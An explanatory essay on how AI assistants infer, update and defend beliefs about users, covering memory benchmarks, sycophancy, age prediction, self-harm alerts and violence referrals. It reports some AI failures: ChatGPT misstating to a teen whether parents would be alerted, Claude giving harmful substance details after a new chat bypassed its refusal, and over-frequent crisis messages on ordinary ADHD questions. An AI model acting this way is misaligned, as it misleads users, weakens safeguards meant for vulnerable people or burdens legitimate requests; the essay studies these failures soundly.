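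2 / (2 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 40%

Redirecting attention towards the current value corrected most of these errors in models from several families, without retraining. Users can't do this themselves, but designers of memory systems can avoid repeating outdated values. A note such as "User no longer follows a gluten-free diet" still names the old diet. For a model with Qwen's weakness, "User follows a Mediterranean diet" would be safer, with the history kept in a log that the model doesn't read.

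Stronger models handle simple changes much better. In a test with up to 256 old values, GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 questions correctly. Newer models can still fail on long chains of dependent changes. With warehouse and software logs of 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the current state correctly in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Both got all 40 right when Guo and colleagues supplied the final state instead of the history. A user's profile will rarely change that many times, but this too suggests giving the assistant the current profile and keeping old versions elsewhere.

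### Changes that nobody announces

Users often don't know what a profile contains, so instead of correcting it they just mention that something has happened. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested 400 such cases. In one, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day, and months later says they have broken a leg. The two statements don't contradict each other, but an assistant shouldn't suggest a cycle route for this week's commute.

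Each case came with three questions. One asked directly whether the old belief still held, one was worded as if it did ("Since the user rides a bike every day..."), and one was an ordinary request whose answer depended on the change. The table shows the share of acceptable answers.

| System | Asked directly | Old belief taken for granted | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 22% | 63% | 55% |
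| Qwen3.5-27B | 59% | 4% | 31% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 2% | 23% | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 0% | 6% | 9% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM | 90% | 77% | 38% | 68% |

Even the best of these models usually went along with an outdated belief when the question presupposed it. An assistant can therefore give the right answer to the most obvious test of a correction, "Do you still think I cycle?", but still rely on the old belief when the user asks for something else.

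Memory software didn't solve the problem by itself. LightMem, the best of the five existing memory tools tested, retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the direct questions, but its search results usually listed the old entry first. When new information arrived, LightMem found the corresponding old entry in 60.5% of cases and marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update.

CUPMEM, designed by Chao and colleagues, makes that decision when the information arrives. It checks which old entries the new information affects, including entries on other subjects, then keeps, replaces or retires each one, or marks the matter as unknown. This raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 9% to 68%. On ordinary requests, however, the model scored only 38% with CUPMEM, well below Gemini's 63% without any memory software. Keeping a profile up to date evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will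 apply it.

Some of the benchmark's answers also look like over-inference. In one case, a user who was used to life in Portland mentions dry heat and a bark scorpion in their boot. The assistant is supposed to conclude that they have moved, but they could be on holiday in Arizona.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) examines preferences that change after events such as a promotion. For example, a user who liked Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice, but never says so. The benchmark has 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation. When a preference has changed, one of the four wrong options fits the old preference.

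The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right, and ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores below chance are possible because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the history. If errors were spread evenly, the outdated option would make up 25% of wrong answers. Its share was higher for all 25 models, but only slightly, averaging 29.2%. Accuracy was also only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty came from working out the user's preference, whether or not it had changed.

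In a smaller test with newer models, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5% on 200 questions about changed preferences. Giving them only the relevant conversations didn't help. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini. So it helps to tell an assistant outright that something has changed, though GPT-6 Astra was still wrong about half the time.

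Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences before and after an experience they had planned, such as a new activity. Only 17.5% of these experiences were followed by large changes in two or more preferences. An assistant that assumes a new experience has changed nothing will therefore usually be right about real people. HorizonBench counts that assumption as an error whenever its generator has included a change. Most annotators picked the intended new preference in 87% of the cases they checked, so the intended answers are not arbitrary. But an assistant that rewrote its profile after every new experience a user mentioned would make many unnecessary changes.

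### Giving way too easily

A system can also revise a profile too readily. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses *persona drift*, in which a system gradually loses a well-supported picture of the user because it treats each passing remark as a reason to revise it.

Belief can be measured by the logarithm of the odds between the true value and a rival. Each remark adds to or subtracts from that logarithm, so a long series of weak remarks can outweigh strong early evidence. Suppose an assistant is 95% sure that a user is vegetarian, which is odds of 19 to 1. She then asks for ten recipes with meat, all for the same dinner party. If the assistant treats each request as separate evidence that divides the odds by 1.4, the ten requests together divide them by about 29. The odds fall to 0.66 and the belief to 40%. If the assistant had counted the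 party as one piece of evidence, it would still be about 93% sure.

Zhang and colleagues' mathematical result assumes that the misleading remarks mostly point the same way. Random noise would largely cancel out, but one dinner party, novel or work project can easily produce many remarks that all point one way.

*Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, can cause a similar fault. It is harder to identify in inferences about the user than in general knowledge. The assistant shouldn't change its answer if Alice insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, because her insistence is weak evidence. But it should normally change its mind if she insists that she feels no pressure at work, because she is the best source on that. Counting how often a model changes its answer when users disagree would not distinguish these cases. *BASIL* (2025) instead assesses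 sycophancy against Bayesian updating, which separates a justified change of mind from an excessive one. In Alice's case, lowering the assistant's estimate from 80% to 17% would be the right response to her denial, and lowering it to zero would be too much.

An assistant that revises a profile too easily also makes it unstable. If its confidence that Alice feels pressure drops to zero when she denies it and returns to certainty when she sighs about her manager, her profile will mostly reflect whatever she said last. An apology and a promise to remember would make the correction look successful in both cases.

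To limit drift, Zhang and colleagues built CORE, which commits each remark to the profile, defers it if it is still unclear, or ignores it if it is irrelevant or temporary. How much a committed remark changes the belief depends on how relevant and clear it is, and on how well it fits what the system already holds.

The PERSIST test first establishes a user's preferences, then adds ambiguous hints, and finally applies pressure such as appeals to authority, urgency or friendship. CORE, trained on a small Llama model, improved robustness compared with reminders, retrieval and other memory methods. The pressure part of the test is harder to interpret than the hints, because a user who insists on a new preference may actually have one, and a system could score well for resisting her even though this would annoy her.

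### Keeping guesses out of the profile

Kim and colleagues show how often a single action misleads. In a collection of book ratings, 6.3% were low ratings for a genre the reader usually rated highly. Readers gave the same genre at least four stars again within their next ten ratings after 64% of these low ratings, compared with 78% of high ratings. A low rating for one fantasy book is therefore only weak evidence that a reader is tiring of fantasy.

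The UAPM system keeps three separate texts about each user. The *profile* holds well-supported statements and is the only text the recommender reads. The *buffer* holds possible interpretations, with the evidence for and against each and what would settle the question. The *rulebook* holds instructions on how much evidence to require when interpreting this user's behaviour.

Suppose a fantasy fan gives three stars to a guide to drawing dragons. The system records two possible explanations in the buffer, that the user is losing interest in fantasy or that they dislike drawing guides. If the user then gives five stars to a fantasy novel and three to another drawing guide, the system adds the dislike of drawing guides to the profile and discards the other explanation. CORE also defers uncertain inferences, but it keeps no lasting list of them, so it has to look at the conversation again if something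 new turns up.

UAPM did better than other profile writers on three tasks when the recommender could read the same amount of text about each user. Removing the buffer or the rulebook made nearly every result worse. The tasks measured how well the system predicted ratings and similar behaviour, so the results don't show whether users would find the profiles fairer or more accurate.

A buffer would have helped the ChatGPT user who asked for bands like Nirvana, because the system could have held "may like Nirvana" there until a second sign appeared. But if the memory page leaves out the buffer, users see only the inferences that have already been added to their profiles. If Nadia deletes the pregnancy entry from her profile but the same guess remains in the buffer, it could return to her profile after two more questions about nausea, so a correction has to apply to the buffer too.

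### Training models to update

Developers can also train the model to revise its inferences better. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user with hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. After each of five rounds, the assistant is told which flight the user chose.

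An ideal Bayesian program starts by treating all 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely, then shifts probability towards those that fit each choice. Ordinary language models learned little after the first round. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* says these models often fell back on simple rules, such as assuming everyone wants the cheapest flight.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models to copy either an assistant that always gave the right answer or the Bayesian program, including its mistakes.

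| | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on right answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian program | 57% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on the Bayesian program | 57% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on the Bayesian program | 55% | 68% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| The Bayesian program itself | 58% | 81% |

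Assistants learned better from educated guesses than from right answers, probably because the guesses show how much a reasonable assistant should believe at each stage. The improvement carried over to hotel recommendations and to shopping for real products.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the trained models had learned to hold beliefs or only to imitate the choices. The Gemma model trained on the Bayesian program matched the program's recommendations 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on right answers. Probes could read the program's beliefs about the user more accurately from this model's internal activity, and changing those internal beliefs partly changed the model's recommendations. When the model chose wrongly, it tended to pick the option the program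 ranked second.

*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains a Llama model on a Bayesian teacher that also chooses which question to ask next. In one version, the model learns to write down its belief before it acts. If that written belief reflected what the model relied on, a user could dispute it directly instead of guessing the assistant's assumptions from its recommendation.

In the flight task, the assistant infers users' preferences from their choices. The users never change those preferences or reject something the assistant has said about them, so the task leaves out the hardest part of correcting a profile. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the order of the evidence made no significant difference to their trained models. That is ideal when preferences are fixed, but a model that ignored order would wrongly give the steak a new vegetarian ordered months ago as much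 weight as the lentils she ordered yesterday. To learn from corrections, a model would need practice with users who change their minds, deny things that are true, and sometimes mention an old preference without wanting it restored.

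## When may an assistant keep to an inference that the user disputes?

An assistant that accepted every correction would also accept false ones. This hardly matters for Alice's email, because she decides what it says. If she denies feeling under pressure, the assistant can leave out the promise to take calls even if it still suspects otherwise. False corrections matter more when accepting them would remove a protection. For example, a fifteen-year-old may claim to be twenty, or someone who has described suicidal thoughts may retract what they said when the assistant mentions a helpline.

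### How much a person's word counts

Philosophers call the presumption that people know their own minds *first-person authority*. When someone says what she thinks, feels or intends, others normally take her to be right unless they have a particular reason for doubt. What she says can be wrong because she doesn't know herself as well as she thinks, or because she isn't being sincere.

*Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010) compared 165 people's ratings of their own personalities, and ratings of them by friends and strangers, with how they did on behavioural tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and related traits, which are hard to see from outside. Friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect, where the wish to think well of oneself can distort self-ratings. All three groups judged traits related to extraversion, such as talkativeness, equally well.

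Alice's denial that she is anxious should therefore count for more than her claim to be unusually clever. But the friends in the study had known the participants in ordinary life, while an assistant that has read a dozen work emails is closer to a stranger, so the results don't show that its judgment deserves as much weight as a friend's. The study was also about lasting traits, so it gives no reason to overrule someone about how she feels tonight.

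Insincerity is a separate problem. Suppose a system is 80% confident that an account belongs to a minor, and the user says she is 24. Any adult would say something similar. If 80% of minors who wanted the adult version would too, the denial is only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times likelier when the inference is false. The starting odds of 4 to 1 therefore become

4 ÷ 1.25 = 3.2

or a probability of about 76%. Alice's denial, which was 20 times likelier if the inference was false, lowered the same starting belief to 17%. The user who says she is 24 certainly knows her own age. Her statement counts for little because a fifteen-year-old would make it too.

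This argument is easy to abuse because anyone can think of a motive for almost any denial. If Alice denies feeling under pressure, for example, perhaps she is embarrassed. Users could never correct an assistant that discounted every denial with a conceivable motive. A motive weakens a denial only if many people for whom the inference is true would actually deny it.

### How ChatGPT predicts age

By December 2025, OpenAI had begun rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT's consumer accounts (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account, the times of day she is active, her usage over time and her stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics she talks about.

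The estimate can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up. It can also change, so an adult may lose the adult version after months of using it. Since August, OpenAI has put accounts that the model places under 18 into ChatGPT for Teens, which limits graphic violence, sexual or violent roleplay and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. OpenAI's stated policy is to default to the under-18 version when it isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information.

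Conversation is a poor guide to a user's age unless the user mentions it. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) tested five popular chatbots in December 2025 and January 2026 with messages written as if by children of particular ages. In the longer tests, each chatbot received six hints, such as a question about second-grade arithmetic or a favourite cartoon, followed by five direct statements of age or school year. The researchers asked for an age estimate after every message.

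| Age of the imaginary child | Estimated under 13 after six hints | Estimated under 13 after a direct statement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 99% |
| 7 | 47% | 99% |
| 9 | 47% | 100% |
| 11 | 7% | 100% |

The hints helped less the closer the child was to 13. Telling 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds, as OpenAI needs to do, is probably harder still, which may be why OpenAI also uses account data.

None of the chatbots blocked the user in any of the 720 experiments with child personas, although all five companies prohibit unsupervised use by under-13s. Some chatbots answered in childish language while maintaining that the user was older. A model can copy a user's style without having estimated her age, so the childish language doesn't by itself show what the researchers call wilful ignorance. The tests used no accounts, so they don't measure OpenAI's account-based system.

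### What is known about the errors

The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so that rate would affect about 12 million of them if the system relied on prediction for all of them. The actual number would be lower because some minors state their real age when they sign up.

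A later test went worse. For *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers at Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, posed as young teenagers on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts about subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version or asked for proof of age, even though it acknowledged the age in its replies. Fowler (2026) quotes one of these replies in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*: "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing."

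So the model writing the replies had the user's age, but the system that chooses the protections either didn't receive it or didn't act on it. A system that relies on long-term patterns may need more than a week to estimate a user's age, and a handful of accounts is too few to estimate an error rate. But when an account is only a few days old and its user keeps saying she is 13, the information is surely incomplete, and OpenAI promised the safer default in such cases.

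TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite error, in which adult subscribers were placed in the teen version. Some of them objected to proving their age with a selfie. These are anecdotes, and OpenAI's help page acknowledges that the prediction isn't perfect but gives no rate for either error. The 12% figure is hard to judge without knowing how many adults the system restricts, because any system can catch more minors by restricting more adults.

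### How sure the system should be

Let p be the probability that a user is a minor, M the harm of treating a minor as an adult, and A the harm of treating an adult as a minor. Restricting the account does less expected harm when

p × M > (1 − p) × A

which rearranges to

p > A / (A + M)

If missing a minor is nine times as bad as restricting an adult, the system should restrict an account when the estimated probability that the user is a minor is at least 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. It should therefore restrict some accounts even though their users are probably adults. Among users at exactly 10%, it would wrongly restrict nine adults for every minor it protected.

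A user can therefore be right to dispute an inference even when the system was right to act on it. In the earlier example, the user's word lowered the estimate only from 80% to 76%, still far above 10%. A document is much stronger evidence. Suppose 95% of adults but only 1% of minors would pass an identity check. Passing it divides the odds that the user is a minor by 95, and the estimate falls from 80% to about 4%, so the system should lift the restriction.

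The threshold also depends on what the adult version contains. In March 2026, OpenAI indefinitely postponed a planned "Adult Mode" that would have included erotic text. If adding erotica made missing a minor 19 times as bad as restricting an adult, rather than nine times, the threshold would fall to 5%, and more adults would have to prove their age, including those with no interest in erotica.

The nine-to-one ratio is an assumption. The company that chooses the real ratio has its own interests and doesn't bear most of the harm from errors. For example, OpenAI shows no ads in accounts that it predicts belong to minors, so it may lose some revenue for each adult it restricts. Publishing the two error rates would let outsiders work out roughly what trade-off OpenAI has made.

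### Proving one's age

If ChatGPT moves an adult into the teen version, she gets an email and a prompt to verify her age. She can also see her age category in the settings. To verify her age, Persona, an outside company, asks for a live selfie, a government ID or, in Italy, possibly both. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once she has verified her age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on her account.

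An advantage of this appeal is that a user wrongly classified as 16 can disprove the conclusion without knowing or discussing whether it came from her homework questions or her late nights. But to correct a mistake that wasn't hers, she has to give more sensitive information than she had given before. She can refuse and keep using ChatGPT with the teen protections on, which makes the requirement easier to defend than if the company had locked her out.

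Not everyone can appeal an age prediction. OpenAI promised in January that wrongly restricted users would always have a fast, simple way to confirm their age. Its help page now says that verification varies by account and that, because of a fault on phones, some people see the option but can't use it. Users can also object by email to the use of their data for age prediction.

Teenagers, unlike adults, may prefer to leave a wrong age inference uncorrected. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* tells parents that if the system wrongly moves a teenager into the adult version, only the teenager can correct it by verifying their age. An appeal process that relies on users to complain will therefore mostly correct errors that restrict them and miss errors that remove protections.

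More data would reduce both errors, but collecting it would intrude further on users' privacy. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* describes a similar Google system that draws on search history and YouTube viewing, and warns that such analysis comes closer to surveillance. This loss of privacy affects every adult, including those whose age the system would have got right without the extra data.

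### Profiles that users can edit

Letting users edit their profiles helps correct ordinary mistakes, but it can also weaken protections for teenagers. In Common Sense Media's *Claude*, an assessment that covers models up to Opus 4.6, testers posed as users aged 13 to 17, although Anthropic requires users to be adults. Claude repeatedly asked their age. When they dodged the question, it assumed they were teenagers and adjusted its answers. But Claude could store a false claim to be an adult in its profile of the user, and users could delete what the profile recorded about their age or about sensitive conversations. Common Sense Media calls this openness a real privacy feature that can also get teenagers less restricted answers.

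I doubt that editing was the biggest gap. The same testers found that opening a new chat often removed the protection, so a teenager would have little need to edit a profile. Claude refused to give details about harmful substances to someone who had shared signs of suicidal thoughts, then provided those details in a new chat, even with memory features on.

A provider can keep records that users can edit separate from those they can't. ChatGPT users can delete an ordinary memory, but they can't type in a new age category, although they can see the current one. This works for age because a document can settle a dispute. It would be much harder to justify a record that a user is suicidal if she couldn't remove it, because no document proves that she has recovered. Such a record should at least expire, since it could otherwise influence answers long after the crisis.

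In Common Sense Media's tests of the teen version of ChatGPT, a tester using an account registered to a 13-year-old described going three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages. The tester then wrote that it had all been a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it and tell no one. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, although it still recommended talking to an adult. The retraction shouldn't have much changed ChatGPT's estimate of whether the user was ill, because a teenager who was joking would send that message, but so might one who was ill and afraid of being found out. ChatGPT could have deleted the memory entry, as any user may ask it to, and continued to treat the user as possibly ill for the rest of the conversation.

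### When someone may be at risk of suicide

Age prediction changes what a user can see. An inference about suicide risk may reach another person, and it is also harder to disprove.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets adults name someone to alert, extending the company's alerts for parents. According to Tech Edition's *ChatGPT introduces a trusted contact feature for users at risk of self-harm*, if ChatGPT detects a serious risk of self-harm, it first warns the user and encourages them to get in touch with the contact. Trained staff then review the case and alert the contact if they agree that the risk is serious. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour and acknowledges that an alert may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing.

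The alert contains no messages from the chat. heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* reports that it says only in general terms that the user discussed self-harm in a potentially concerning way, and encourages the contact to get in touch. The user agrees to the arrangement in advance, chooses the contact, can change or remove them at any time, and learns of the concern before they do. If the inference is wrong, she has to explain that to a friend who calls, which is a fairly small burden.

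Teenagers have less say over who receives alerts about them, since these go to a parent whose account is linked to theirs. Common Sense Media found the alerts unreliable. Its testers opened more than a dozen new linked accounts and described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour, but no alert arrived. In weeks of wider testing before and after the launch of the teen version, four alerts arrived, one of them three days after the first serious disclosure. Neither of the later two gave the time of the conversation.

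Common Sense Media concludes that the alerts depend more on a long history of such conversations than on how serious any one of them is, but four alerts are weak evidence for a rule. OpenAI told the group that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. That could explain some of the missing alerts, though some test accounts had been linked for longer. Either way, parents can't take the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well.

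An alert can do harm even when the inference is right. One of the invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, and a message to him might have put her in danger. An adult can avoid this by choosing a friend to receive the alert. A teenager can object to the recipient without disputing the inference, and an appeal limited to whether she is at risk would not address that objection.

An assistant should also be careful about what it tells the user beforehand. In one test, ChatGPT told a 16-year-old that it would not contact their parents, although the account had parental notifications turned on. Anthropic has a safer rule for a similar situation. When Claude refers someone to a crisis helpline, it shouldn't make categorical claims about confidentiality or whether authorities will be involved, because practices vary.

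For a milder response, such as mentioning a helpline, an assistant can act on much weaker evidence and ignore a denial with little harm. But teenagers who often see such messages may stop reading them. ChatGPT gave crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) for which Common Sense Media's psychiatrists thought none were needed.

### When someone may be planning violence

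In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. According to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

OpenAI told the Canadian government in a letter that its reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules then required for a referral. It has since relaxed those rules and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*, may now refer a user who has named neither a target nor a time. The Logic quotes OpenAI as saying that it would refer the same account today.

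The case shows the harm a missed threat can do, but not how many innocent people OpenAI will report to the police under the new rule. If missing an attack is 999 times as bad as wrongly reporting someone, the threshold formula implies that OpenAI should report anyone with a 0.1% chance of carrying one out. Of every 1,000 people reported at that probability, about 999 would be harmless, including novelists and people with a dark sense of humour. A police visit can be frightening or dangerous, and a department that received thousands of such reports might give each one little attention.

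A company can also order a human review or ban the account instead of reporting the user. A human review intrudes on the user's privacy, but much less than a police visit, so a company can reasonably start one on weak evidence and require more before going further. A ban is quick but of limited use by itself. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only later.

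A user's denial is weak evidence at this stage, because someone planning an attack would deny it as readily as a novelist would. Telling her about a referral to the police could also help her hide evidence or act sooner. That is a reason to delay telling her, but it no longer applies once the police have found nothing. She should then learn what happened and be able to have the flag removed, since a harmless person can't object to a report she never hears about.

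Referrals are separate from requests from the authorities. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), in force since 1 January, the company gives user data to governments only under valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury.

### Refusing without judging the user

With many harmful requests, an assistant can avoid the dispute by not inferring anything about the person. Anthropic tells Claude to decline technical details that would help someone make a weapon, however the user frames the request. A chemist who says she has honest reasons may well be telling the truth, and she still won't get the details. But Claude doesn't have to suggest that she is lying, because it would refuse anyone.

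Claude's child-safety rules can't be so neutral, because the same words may be harmless from one user and dangerous from another. Claude must not make unstated assumptions that make a request about a minor seem safer, such as reading amorous language as platonic. Once Claude has refused a request for child-safety reasons, it must treat later requests in that conversation with extreme caution. An innocent user whom Claude has misunderstood can't easily end that caution by explaining herself, though the rule applies only to that conversation.

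### Keeping the cues secret

When Claude refuses for reasons of child safety, Anthropic also wants it to state the principle behind the refusal without revealing which cues it noticed, where the line is or what test it applied. Its stated reason is that describing the boundary teaches people how to reword a request to get past it. This reason is strong when the cues lie in the phrasing, which is easy to change. It would be weaker for a cue that is hard to fake, such as an account's age.

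The best way for users to challenge an inference is to look at the evidence and explain it, which they can't do if the assistant keeps the evidence secret. The father whom Gemini mistook for a golfer could correct the mistake as soon as he heard about the photos. A user whom Claude suspects of something much worse is told only a principle, which she probably agrees with, so she has no evidence to explain.

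OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to transparency about the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour. A developer can meet that commitment and still keep some cues secret by publishing what it tries to detect, what happens to people it flags and how often it is wrong. OpenAI does part of this for age prediction. It lists the kinds of signal it uses but not their weights, so users can understand roughly how the prediction works without learning how to evade it.

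A user has less need to know the cues behind an inference if she can prove it false without them. She can prove her age, so a fair appeal process for age inferences can keep the cues secret without much loss. It still needs to tell her that the system has classified her, offer a check that doesn't demand more data than necessary, and act promptly on the result.

A user can't produce a document proving that she has no harmful intentions. She can only appeal on the evidence, so a reviewer has to see it on her behalf. The reviewer should be someone other than the person who made the decision, and should be able to read the flagged messages in context, hear her explanation and reverse the decision. The Dun and Bradstreet ruling set up a similar arrangement for credit scorers' trade secrets.

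Anthropic's rule makes such a review harder because it covers Claude's reasoning as well as its reply. Anthropic may want to stop users from reading the cues in the visible reasoning. But if Claude never writes down what it noticed, a reviewer has to reconstruct it from the conversation, and a model's later explanation of its own decision is poor evidence. A log hidden from users would give reviewers a record to check and keep the cues from people who want to exploit them. Outside auditors could use the same log to count the wrong flags, including those against people who never appealed.
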